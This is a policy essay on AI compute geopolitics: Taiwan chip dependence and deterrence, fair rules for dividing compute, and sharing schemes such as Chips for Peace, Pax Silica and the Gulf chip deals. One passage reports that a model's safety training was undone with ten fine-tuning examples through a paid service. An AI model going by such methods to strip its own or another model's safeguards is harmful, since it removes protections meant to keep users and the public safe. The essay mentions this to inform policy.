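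US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the December ceremony that less than 2 per cent of the cutting-edge chips Americans use had been made in America. He expected domestic factories to meet 40 and then 50 per cent of American demand, but Mint gives no date for either target. Even at 50 per cent, losing Taiwan's chips would be a severe shock. Of the nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging facilities TSMC had under way in October, 13 were in Taiwan and only five or six were overseas, including one in Japan where it plans to make 3-nanometre chips from 2028.

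The estimate that the United States won't become independent of Taiwan before 2030 still looks reasonable. More fabs have gone up since Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's 2025 count, but American demand has grown too, and the packaging problem remains.

### Would chips change Beijing's decision?

Defense Priorities thinks chips give China little reason either to invade Taiwan or to hold back. If economic losses could deter Beijing, it would wait to invade until it could make its own chips. If Beijing were willing to risk a war with the United States to take Taiwan, a chip shortage wouldn't stop it. Defense Priorities therefore recommends that the United States ease tensions while it diversifies its chip supply, because a war to protect the chips would do far more harm than losing them.

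This argument oversimplifies the choice. China might expect the United States to stay out, in which case economic losses would make up much of the harm it expected to suffer from an attack. If China waited until it was self-sufficient in chips, peace could also last for many years. It planned to make 40 per cent of the semiconductors it used by 2020, but Chinese firms made only 5.9 per cent. Defense Priorities has a stronger case for doubting that chips would matter if Taiwan declared independence, since China's leaders might then feel they had to act regardless of the consequences.

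Pham and Scholten think supply chains still deter China from attacking Taiwan because China would lose access to a whole network of suppliers. They call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers joined their shields. The amount of trade is not the deterrent, in their view. Russia invaded Ukraine despite its large energy exports to Europe and later found other buyers, but China couldn't replace ASML's machines so easily.

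Pham and Scholten's argument is strongest for deterring an invasion to capture the factories. It is weaker for deterrence in general, because the controls already deny China the most advanced machines, so nobody can threaten to take them away. China could still lose access to less advanced tools, design software and licensed H200s. Pham and Scholten accept that controls reduce this remaining leverage by pushing China to develop its own suppliers. They want narrow controls with clear conditions for lifting them.

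In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Matthew Pottinger, a former White House official, proposes preserving the same dependence by restricting tools for older chips as well, so that China has to keep importing chips and would fear losing them in a war. He notes that in 2014, years before the main American controls, China's government set out its goal of dominating the industry. This is good evidence that lifting the controls wouldn't make China content to depend on others. But the controls give Chinese companies more reason to buy from domestic suppliers, so Pottinger's plan could end that dependence sooner.

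### Deterrence before, during and after the move

Before TSMC began moving production abroad, an attack on Taiwan would have cut off the supply of nearly all the most advanced logic chips. That was when the United States had the strongest interest in defending the factories and China could have hurt American industry most. An attack would also have hurt China while it could still buy the chips freely. The export controls of October 2022 reduced what China stood to lose, at a time when the United States still had almost no replacement for Taiwan.

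While chip production moves to Arizona, China's two possible motives favor different timing. If Beijing wants to slow American AI, it should attack before the Arizona plants can supply most of what American developers need. If it mainly wants Taiwan, it has a reason to wait, because the United States may become less willing to fight for the island as it depends less on Taiwan. Waiting would also give China time to make more of its own chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that politics matters most to Beijing. If they are right, the move to Arizona may make an early attack less likely.

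After the move, destroying Taiwan's factories would do much less damage to American AI, so an attack for that purpose would make little sense. But an attack for political reasons might become less risky. Pham and Scholten warn that a United States with enough factories of its own would be less willing to defend Taiwan's, and that China would also have less to lose if it had become self-sufficient. American leaders could still decide to defend Taiwan to protect their alliances or its democracy, but chips would no longer be a strong reason.

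Pham and Scholten accept an Arizona fab as insurance if the rest of the supply chain stays spread among allies, but they oppose copying the whole chain inside the United States. This approach makes sense for deterring the seizure of factories, but it does less to protect American computing from a blockade of Taiwan. The most useful early step against a blockade is to build packaging plants outside Taiwan, so that the Arizona fabs can supply finished AI chips without relying on the island. TSMC is still building so much in Taiwan that the island's share of production will probably fall slowly, so Beijing is unlikely to see any single year as its last chance to slow American AI.

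## What could be shared, and what would count as a fair share

While chip factories are running at full capacity, more compute for one country mostly means less for another. CNAS wants Washington to make sure that every chip goes to its highest-value use, which leaves open whose benefit counts as value. The form of the share also matters, since a government that asks for a share of compute could receive chips, time on chips located elsewhere, use of finished models, copies of the models' weights, or money.

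### What each kind of access is worth

| Good | What the recipient can do | What the giver can take back | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Train, adapt and run any model under its own laws | Only future deliveries and support | Military use or resale that nobody sees |
| Hosted computing time | Much the same, within the provider's terms | All of it, at once | Use by a hidden third party, though the provider can check |
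| Access to models | Use a finished model and sometimes adapt it | All of it, at once | Hacking or fraud, though safeguards limit both |
| Model weights | Run and adapt one model on its own computers | Nothing | Removal of the safeguards |
| Money | Buy whatever is for sale | Only future payments | Corruption or spending on something else |

Hosting chips also has local benefits. *The geography of AI compute*, from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), lists faster responses for nearby users, jobs, and legal authority over the hardware. Providing computing time needs less money up front than hosting chips. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) add that a giver can adjust the amount of computing time as the recipient's needs change. They distinguish rented hardware,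 which suits teams designing their own systems, from rented ready-made tools, which suit developers who only want to build an application.

Keeping weights secret protects less than it seems to. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did this through OpenAI's paid service for adapting models, without access to the weights. A provider therefore has to watch how customers adapt a model as well as how they use it.

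Money gives the recipient the most choice, but it can't buy chips that no one is selling. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose raising money through a token tax, which a country could collect without hosting any AI hardware. Developers bill customers by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. A 10 per cent tax on a $1 bill would send $0.10 to the government of the country where the customer used the model, and cloud companies would check the token counts. Because revenue would depend on use, a country where few people are online would collect little. Irwin and colleagues also have no settled way to tax people who run models on their own machines.

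### Compute North, South and Desert

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, contains the best-known map of who hosts AI chips. In October 2023, the researchers searched the websites and customer pages of six large cloud companies: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. These companies organise their services into "cloud regions", clusters of connected data centres near a city, and customers choose which region does their work. The researchers recorded which Nvidia chips each region offered and interviewed ten experts to help explain the pattern.

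"Compute North vs. Compute South" counted 187 cloud regions, treating Hong Kong's as separate from China's, and only 101 of them offered AI chips. The "Compute North" is the 17 countries where customers could rent an A100 or H100, the chips then most useful for training. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", offered nothing better than the V100, a 2017 chip that is good enough to run many trained models. The rest of the world is the "Compute Desert".

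The categories are meant to reflect governments' legal power over AI. A government in the Compute North could require an inspection before anyone trains a model in its territory. One in the Compute South has little control over training but can decide which models run in local data centres. For countries in the Compute Desert, models are trained and run abroad, under foreign law.

Counts of cloud regions are a poor guide to how much compute a country has, because a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22, although the United States has far more AI compute. Taiwan fell into the Compute South despite its chip factories. Finland fell into the Compute Desert even though it hosted LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips.

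The count also left out Google's TPUs, companies' private clusters and small local providers. Computer Weekly reports that Yotta, an Indian company, runs more than 16,000 H100s, and that Cassava Technologies is installing 12,000 Nvidia chips across South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. A later Oxford census covered nine providers, three of them European. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the census found AI chips in 132 regions and 33 countries, but South Africa was still the only African country on the list.

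Computing power can also be located in one country and controlled from another. According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, American companies run 87 of those 132 regions, but only 26 of the 132 are in the United States. At least 61 American-run regions are in other countries, whose governments share authority over them with the US government. The OECD now collects similar data automatically and sorts sites into four tiers by their best chip. It still can't report how many chips each site has, because the cloud companies don't disclose the number.

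Whether the gap will close without sharing depends on its cause, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues leave two explanations open. New chips may just take longer to reach distant markets, or cloud companies may keep their training chips where the first big customers were, because developers elsewhere can use them remotely with little loss of speed. In the second case, the gap could last for decades.

### Three motives for sharing

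Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit sharing, meaning efforts to give other countries more of what advanced AI yields. Which goods would be shared, and with whom, depends on the motive.

Those who want inclusive growth care about poor people's incomes and services. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could take over the labour-intensive work that many poorer countries sell abroad. Money or cheap access to useful applications would help these people sooner than a cluster for training models. Often they need to get online first, since only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

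Technological self-determination means that a country can develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. Sharing with this goal favours chips, model weights and training for engineers. It also favours countries that already have enough electricity and skilled people to use them, so India or Brazil is a more natural recipient than Malawi. But not every government will put independence first. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it for countries behind the frontier.

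The third motive is geopolitical. A leading state may share AI to win partners, expand its companies' markets, or persuade others to accept safety standards and enforce export controls. It will prefer to share hosted computing time and model access, because it can withdraw them, and will choose recipients whose cooperation it needs. Clare, Manning and Dennis observe in their summary of the study that this dependence is a serious problem for a recipient seeking independence, but that the giver may welcome it. Indonesia, for example, could therefore see a trap in an offer that the United States considers generous.

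### Six rules of division

An equal share per person is the simplest rule, but a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access and could make little direct use of their share. Dividing by economic size sends compute to places that can already use it, which preserves today's inequalities. A rule based on need favours those who gain most from each chip, but a very poor country may need other things more than compute.

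Sharing in proportion to contribution is hard to calculate, even if it sounds fair. ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers could each say that the whole output depends on them, so their claims would add up to far more than there is to divide. People whose writing was used to train the models could also claim a share.

A rule could instead reward countries that accept safety conditions, such as inspections or limits on dangerous uses. This would give governments a reason to cooperate, and poor countries could qualify as well as rich ones. But whoever holds the compute will probably write the conditions, and could add demands unrelated to safety. Markets now allocate chips roughly by ability to pay, wherever export controls allow a sale. This directs chips to buyers who expect to earn a lot from them and leaves out anyone whose work is valuable but unprofitable.

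### What three of the rules would give

The table compares present shares with those that three of these rules would give. It uses rounded United Nations population estimates (8.2 billion people worldwide) and International Monetary Fund GDP figures ($117 trillion worldwide at market exchange rates) for 2025. The need rule makes each person's share inversely proportional to their country's average income, so someone in a country with half the average income gets twice as much.

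| | Share now | Equal per person | By GDP | By need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 4% | 26% | Under 1% |
| China | 10% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| European Union | About 5% | 5% | 18% | 1% |
| Rest of the world | About 13% | 73% | 39% | 87% |

The American and Chinese shares are Epoch AI's October estimates. The European figure, which NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* gives as just under 5 per cent, comes from the older cluster data and is less comparable. The last row is the remainder. In the need column, each group is counted as one country. Calculating need separately for every country would give the rest of the world even more.

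The United States holds about seventeen times the computing power it would have if shares followed population, and nearly three times what it would have if they followed GDP. The European Union has a large grievance under the GDP rule but almost none under the population rule. China would gain under all three rules, though only slightly under the need rule. Adjusting GDP for local prices would give China a larger share than the United States under the GDP rule, at roughly 20 per cent to 15.

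No American government would give up most of its country's compute to match any of these columns. A rule covering only new chips is easier to imagine. Suppose every country put a tenth of its new chips into a pool for the rest of the world, and the total stock kept doubling every nine months. After a year, the rest of the world's share would have risen from 13 to about 18 per cent, and the American share would have fallen from 72 to about 68 per cent, so the United States would keep its lead. While chip factories were running at full capacity, other buyers would get fewer chips.

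### Hard cases

Under the equal-per-person rule, a poor country of 100 million people would get about 240,000 H100-equivalents, based on a world stock of very roughly 20 million at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's figures imply. At OpenAI's ratio of electricity to computing, running them continuously would take about 260 megawatts, as much as 210,000 American homes use. A country that already can't reliably power its hospitals shouldn't use its electricity this way. It could instead take its share as computing time abroad, or rent the chips to someone else and keep the money. Renting them out serves the growth motive well, but it leaves the country no more able to build its own AI.

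The second case is a country that is likely to pass chips on. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, although it doesn't prove that any particular shipment was illegal. Cutting such a country's share would punish its hospitals and universities for what a few traders did. It makes more sense to provide the share as hosted computing time instead of chips. Customers can secretly resell hosted time too, but a provider that discovers this can cut off access the same day, whereas it can't recover a chip that has been smuggled into China.

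Any rule of fairness is harder to apply to a rival such as China. China is richer than most countries, so it has a weak claim based on need, and it may refuse safety conditions set by the United States. But excluding it could add to its fear of permanent decline, and that fear makes preventive war attractive. Like Mueller, Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States could reassure competitors by sharing some benefits. But they also cite models of AI races in which sharing technology gives a rival more reason to race, because a smaller gap improves its chance of winning.

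Money, medicines developed with AI, and model access are safer to offer a rival than chips, because they make peace more valuable without adding as much to its military power. But a rival will discount anything the giver can easily withdraw, and chips are hard to withdraw. The case for sharing with China to avoid a war rests on prudence rather than fairness. If posing a danger entitled a country to a larger share, peaceful countries would get less than threatening ones, and governments would have a reason to look threatening.

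### Whether owners owe a share

One objection to every rule above is that investors paid for the chips and took the risk that AI would not earn the money back, so people who risked nothing have no claim to the chips. Forced sharing would also discourage further investment, and Clare and colleagues accept that redistributing scarce resources could slow progress at the frontier. Forced sharing may be unnecessary anyway, because companies want customers everywhere and models are getting cheaper to run. According to a figure Gomes cites, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in under two years.

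The last point is a good reply to demands for access to ordinary models. It is a weaker reply to countries that want to train their own, because the cost of using old models has fallen much faster than the cost of training new ones.

It is also strange to defend export controls by appealing to ownership, because Nvidia owns its chips and wants to sell more of them to China. Strictly respecting its property rights would widen Chinese access. A Chinese buyer who objects to the controls is asking Washington to permit a sale, which is a much smaller demand than asking Nvidia to give chips away.

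Ownership also does not normally exempt anyone from tax. AI companies rely on publicly funded science, courts and power grids, and on text written by people all over the world. This reliance justifies some contribution, but mostly to the governments that provided the services. Sharing with a country that provided none of them needs a further justification, such as a duty to relieve severe poverty or to pay for text its people wrote. The companies' own commitments strengthen that case slightly. "Broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's charter, and Google DeepMind's stated mission is to make AI benefit everyone. Such statements create an expectation, but a foreign government could hardly enforce it.

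The fairness of a scheme depends heavily on how it obtains its chips. Seizing them would wrong owners who had bought them lawfully. If governments instead used tax revenue to buy computing time at the market price, owners would be no worse off than in any other sale, and the dispute would be about how much taxpayers in rich countries should give.

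## Proposed and existing schemes for sharing access

A government that shares compute usually wants something in return. It may want the recipient to control its own AI developers, help pay for a joint project, or side with it against a rival. The government's aim largely determines which countries can join a scheme. How well those countries keep their promises depends partly on what they would lose by leaving.

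### Access in return for restraint

The best-known precedent comes from nuclear energy. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers help other countries use the technology peacefully, a plan known as Atoms for Peace. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, to promote nuclear energy and check that the agency's help served no military purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange explicit by having countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Under Article IV they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible.

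The bargain probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, and nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme explain some of the difference.

The bargain also failed in ways relevant to sharing chips. India, which never joined the treaty, tested its first nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets any member leave with three months' notice, and a country that leaves keeps the knowledge it has gained.

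*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts the bargain to AI. It proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group whose members make three commitments. They would regulate their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits, especially with poorer members, and keep dangerous systems away from non-members, partly through export controls. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them. A central body would set the standards, each government would write them into national law, and outside experts and other members would check compliance. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models.

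O'Keefe recognizes the danger, illustrated by India's test, that a member could take its share of chips or model weights and then abandon its promises. Most of the benefits he suggests are therefore ones a supplier can withdraw, such as cheap access to finished models, computing capacity reserved for running them, and cash. But a government that wants independence will find these the least attractive, and O'Keefe admits that China may offer help with fewer conditions. He wants the recipients to say which benefits would make joining worthwhile.

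Expulsion should hurt a country more with chips than with reactors, because chips go out of date quickly while a reactor can produce plutonium for decades. If the world's stock of compute keeps doubling every nine months, an expelled country that kept all its chips but got no new ones would lose three quarters of its share within eighteen months. This would deter a country that wanted to stay competitive, but it would do less to deter one that wanted to train a single dangerous model, which might take only a few months.

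### Four institutions built on chips

Belfield (2024) works out a similar exchange in more detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes four institutions, and access to advanced chips is a main reason to take part in each.

The first is national regulation. A company planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, initially 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would have to notify its government and eventually get approval. A company that refused oversight couldn't build up a large cluster. The second is an International AI Agency, which would align national rules, check compliance and promote access for countries that have little AI of their own.

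Under the third, a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the best chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield bases this on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without IAEA safeguards. He thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. The agreement would need active help from only a few governments, and it would leave nearly all other computing unrestricted because it covers only the best chips.

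The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. Belfield compares it with the F-35 fighter program, in which buyers who contributed more got more access and more of the work. The clusters would be in the United States, and Washington would probably make the final decisions. Allies could object, or withdraw their money and supplies.

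Belfield ranks this project against a purely private one and a purely American one on seven qualities. The project comes first on five of them, including peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgment, but he gives a good reason for the one on peacefulness. Washington would find it hard to prepare a surprise attack with advanced AI if it had to persuade several allies and companies first, and the project would produce schedules and test results, parts of which it could show to China. China would be less reassured if Washington could overrule its partners.

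Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency at first. He accepts that the agreement could increase tension with Beijing, but points out that existing controls already deny China the best chips, whereas his scheme would set out how to get them. This would be an improvement, because it would give Beijing clear conditions that it could meet. But Beijing would have to believe that Washington would grant access once it met them, and it might see inspectors in its data centres as spies.

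Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty say it divides the world into countries that may have a dangerous technology and countries that may not. A chips agreement is open to the same complaint, because it would let the countries with chip factories judge everyone else. Belfield expects importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent this.

Such institutions can also be slow to develop. The IAEA agreed on its model inspection terms about thirteen years after its founding, and Belfield says the institutions he proposes may take years or decades. The American part of his first institution relied on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

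### Pooling by middle powers

Countries that don't want to depend on American approval could pool their researchers and compute. Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some compute but too little to stay at the frontier alone, build advanced models together. Abecassis and colleagues would let the founders decide the exact membership, and suggest that other countries could join as research partners with fewer rights.

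Pooling makes sense because a model costs the same to train however many countries share it. The blueprint projects that between 2025 and 2028 the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A developer would need to spend more than the cost of one run, because keeping up takes several runs and many experiments. The projection may also be too low. It puts a leading run at $1.1 billion in 2026, while Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by then.

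Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff, and could receive licences to the models in proportion to their contributions. Governments would oversee the project, but appointed managers would run it, because Abecassis and colleagues fear the slow decision-making by consensus that has held back other international projects. A member that left would presumably lose its licences and cheap access but keep any computers on its own territory.

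Abecassis and colleagues also expect their proposed scheme to attract talent. They calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people born in Canada or India who have long worked in California, so it counts researchers who might have a reason to leave and does not measure how many would.

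The European Union already has a smaller version of the proposed pooling. The Commission and participating countries buy supercomputers together through a joint body called EuroHPC, and researchers and companies apply for time on them. Countries outside the EU can take part, and Britain joined in 2024. Jupiter, the German machine in the programme, has 24,000 AI chips. If each is roughly equal to an H100, that is about 1.4 per cent of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

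The EU's planned gigafactories are much larger. Five of them would provide about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if they used Nvidia's B200, about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Europe would have to devote nearly all of this to one project to compete even with that 2025 total, but it also wants the machines to serve start-ups, universities and industry. Choosing a single model to train would also be politically harder than giving every member state some computing time, because only one team could lead the project.

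According to the blueprint's notes, the plan assumes that members can keep buying American chips, so a project meant to protect them from a US cut-off would need the United States to allow those sales every time it expanded. Belfield considered a project by American allies without the United States and thought it a poor second choice. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could in theory withhold parts of the chip supply chain in response to an American cut-off, but the three in Asia rely on the United States for defence against China.

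A successful project would make coercion such as the June 2026 order to Anthropic less damaging, and so could make allied governments less anxious about losing access. Its effect on the rivalry between the United States and China is less clear. A third group at the frontier might give both countries another competitor to race. But France, Canada and Japan seem unlikely to jointly use AI to disarm China, so Beijing would have less to fear from their success than from an American monopoly.

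Even if the partnership never reached the frontier, it would leave its members with better data, more trained staff and computers they could use for other things.

### Supply to American partners

The United States has its own partner group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. By the summer of 2026 it included 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Argentina, Kazakhstan, India and Qatar among the members.

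The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little sharing of compute. They say only that they "will endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the technologies of the AI economy. The declaration sets no amounts, no procedure for settling disputes and no penalty for leaving. Bean describes the arrangement as hub-and-spoke, in which the United States makes a separate agreement with each partner based on what that partner can contribute.

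Ten members went further on 15 November 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). In San Francisco, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom agreed to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure together. Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026) reports that they also want to coordinate against economic coercion and help enforce one another's protective rules.

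Singapore signed Pax Silica but still faced American suspicion. The BIS rule released at almost the same time put it among the five countries whose own companies need a licence for advanced chips. Access to chips therefore seems to depend on what Washington decides about each country, and membership of Pax Silica doesn't guarantee it.

The group's projects are also small so far. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and asks how governments will pay for and monitor them. Bean puts the request for the Panama project at $50 billion, an implausible figure for a pilot scheme. He thinks the cargo data could help enforce export controls on chips, but he finds few tangible results and warns that partners will lose interest if they see no clear benefit.

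Supporters also credit the group with diplomatic gains. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) notes that Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January, and presents this as a diplomatic success that decades of negotiation had not produced. The two countries did sign the same text, but each had its own good reasons to want American chips, and neither had to promise the other anything of substance.

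Under a second American scheme, the AI Exports Program, the Commerce Department has chosen 33 groups of companies, each offering foreign buyers a complete set of AI products, from hardware to applications. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* reports that 19 companies lead these groups and that there were 78 applications. The chosen groups get help with marketing but no contract. They also get priority when they apply for export licences and federal finance, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) also mentions the faster export reviews. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply with a group assembled for a single deal.

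Recipients in the US AI Exports Program are paying customers, so a poor country gains only if someone lends it the money. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that Washington must use the programme for economic statecraft, or it will only approve deals that companies would have made anyway. They have a good point, because a faster licence helps only where export controls were the obstacle, and many countries lack the electricity or the money.

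### Chips for the Gulf

The largest chip transfers under these schemes come from American agreements with Gulf states. The United States had blocked major sales to the region because it feared the chips would reach China. In 2025 it authorised Saudi Arabia and the UAE to buy up to 35,000 chips each. On 23 November 2026 it approved 300,000 for Qatar, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), and a week later Nvidia announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 in Israel by 2030. These chips will arrive over several years, if buyers complete their orders.

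The UAE has the best terms. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) explains that a US rule of July 2026 moved the country into a group with close American allies. The rule let eight US companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, equip their data centres there without a licence. It gave the same freedom to G42 and its subsidiary Core42, the UAE's main AI computing companies, but only until 6 April 2027. If they haven't become American companies by then, they must ask the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an opinion on their status. BIS hasn't explained what becoming an American company would involve, so the UAE is planning multi-billion-dollar data centres without knowing what terms it will have in summer 2027.

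Saudi Arabia is getting chips more slowly. Nvidia announced in May 2025 that it would supply Humain, the kingdom's state-owned AI company, with hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, starting with 18,000. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes a further agreement in October 2026 for about 27,000. About 6,000 were due to start arriving by the end of that year. The other 21,000 were due to start arriving from mid-2027, but still depend on final agreements.

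The Gulf states get the local benefits of hosting this compute, but American companies keep control of most of it. Humain will reserve about 60 per cent of its new capacity, measured in electrical power, for an unnamed American customer. In Qatar, up to 200,000 of the 300,000 chips will go into data centres owned by American companies.

This arrangement partly addresses the fear that exporting chips will spread dangerous capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes some national security officials and analysts who think that risk outweighs the benefits of selling AI beyond a few close allies. Their argument has little force against an American company's data centre in Doha, provided the company knows its customers, but more against the remaining 100,000 chips, which will go to Qatar's state-owned AI company. Even if those chips were only as fast as H100s, they could in principle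 do the computation for the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in little more than a day. CNAS (2025) favoured working with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on data centres, but with security measures and limits to ensure that neither overtook the United States in compute.

The conditions are largely political. Washington wants assurance that the chips won't be diverted to China, investment in American AI and support in the region. According to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal, the UAE got its approval after helping the American military campaign in the Middle East. A Gulf state that fell out with Washington would lose access to new chips and probably to much of the software that runs on them. It would also have spent billions on buildings that are of little use without the chips.

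American policy may change even if the partner behaves well. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, describes the uncertainty after President Trump threatened in November to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. Essaid thinks local companies could benefit if American ones hold back, but the local companies would still need American chips.

The agreements probably reduce the risk of disputes between Washington and the Gulf states, because both sides now have a lot to lose. They also put valuable targets close to a war. Strikes in March 2026 hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it couldn't restore some customers' data stored in only one of its zones there.

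### What China offers instead

China presents its own offers as an alternative to American groups. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, provisionally based in Shanghai, that would be open to all countries and help poorer ones build AI capacity. China had already sponsored a UN resolution on capacity building in 2024, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus. Tseng reports that when a journalist asked about the San Francisco declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings".

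China can share models and training for engineers much more easily than chips, because its own developers want more chips than Huawei can make. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 cost China almost nothing to share, and a recipient keeps its copy even if it later quarrels with Beijing. However, the recipient still needs hardware to run the model, and that hardware will usually be American. If Huawei's production grows, China could offer complete data centres, and the recipient would then depend on Beijing for repairs and replacements much as the UAE depends on Washington.

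An organisation open to everyone could lower tension if the United States joined or at least worked with it. But China would host it and probably have the most influence over its agenda. Poorer countries could gain bargaining power from having two suppliers, unless each supplier made them agree not to deal with the other.

### Universal schemes

The United Nations has the widest membership but almost no compute. In 2024, its advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to help countries get computing power, data and skills. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion for such a fund at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. At the spring's rental prices, $3 billion would rent roughly 68,000 B200s for a year. That is under 1 per cent of the compute the world had at the end of 2025, and the fund would also have to pay for data and skills training.

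The fund could still be useful. Many poor countries need a few hundred chips and people who can use them, and $3 billion would pay for a lot of small projects. But contributions would be voluntary, so donors could stop paying at any time. The United States, which has most of the world's compute, is also unlikely to support the fund, because the Trump administration has rejected central control of AI by international bodies.

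Other universal proposals have been more ambitious about compute. Belfield mentions a French government commission that proposed a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" mechanism to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries. One per cent of the largest American cloud companies' planned investment for 2026 would alone be nearly $7 billion, more than twice what the UN has asked for.

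The New Delhi summit made wider access one of its main themes, and the countries that endorsed its declaration welcomed a charter on spreading AI resources. The charter is voluntary, so it obliges no government to supply chips or computing time. India does more at home, where it rents tens of thousands of chips to its own start-ups and researchers at subsidised prices. It also joined Pax Silica during the summit, so it evidently thought that a universal declaration would not be enough to secure its own supply.

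These schemes would do little to reduce the danger of war between the great powers, because the money wouldn't go to the countries most likely to fight over AI. They could reduce resentment among countries that have almost no compute. They also raise fewer fears about dangerous capabilities, since a few hundred chips can't train a frontier model.

### Gathering the chips instead

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft agreement that would concentrate chips rather than spread them. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The BIS rule on foreign data centres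 starts at 758 H100s, so the draft would apply to much smaller users. Members could keep running existing models on the monitored chips.

If it worked, the draft's limit on computation would remove the main cause of preventive war over AI, because no state would have to strike early if none could pull ahead. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, which would eventually reduce the computation developers need to below the limit. Compliance with a ban on research would be much harder to check than compliance with a ban on large clusters, because a few people with laptops can do some of the research.

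Enforcing the draft agreement could itself lead to war. It would let members impose sanctions on a country or group trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military force. Advocates of mutual assured AI malfunction want states to threaten the same preventive attack, but under the draft, members would have agreed on the limits beforehand. Clear limits would make accidental provocation less likely. But countries outside the agreement would not have consented to them, and those with nuclear weapons could retaliate.

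Many governments would also object to giving up the benefits of better AI because of a danger they may not believe in. Poor countries in particular would have to accept that today's AI leaders keep the best existing models while nobody is allowed to train better ones. The draft makes sense only if superintelligence is as dangerous as the draft's supporters think, whereas Chips for Peace and Belfield's institutions would have some value even if the main danger were misuse.

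### The schemes compared

The table leaves out national regulation, which is a condition of several schemes rather than a way to share compute.

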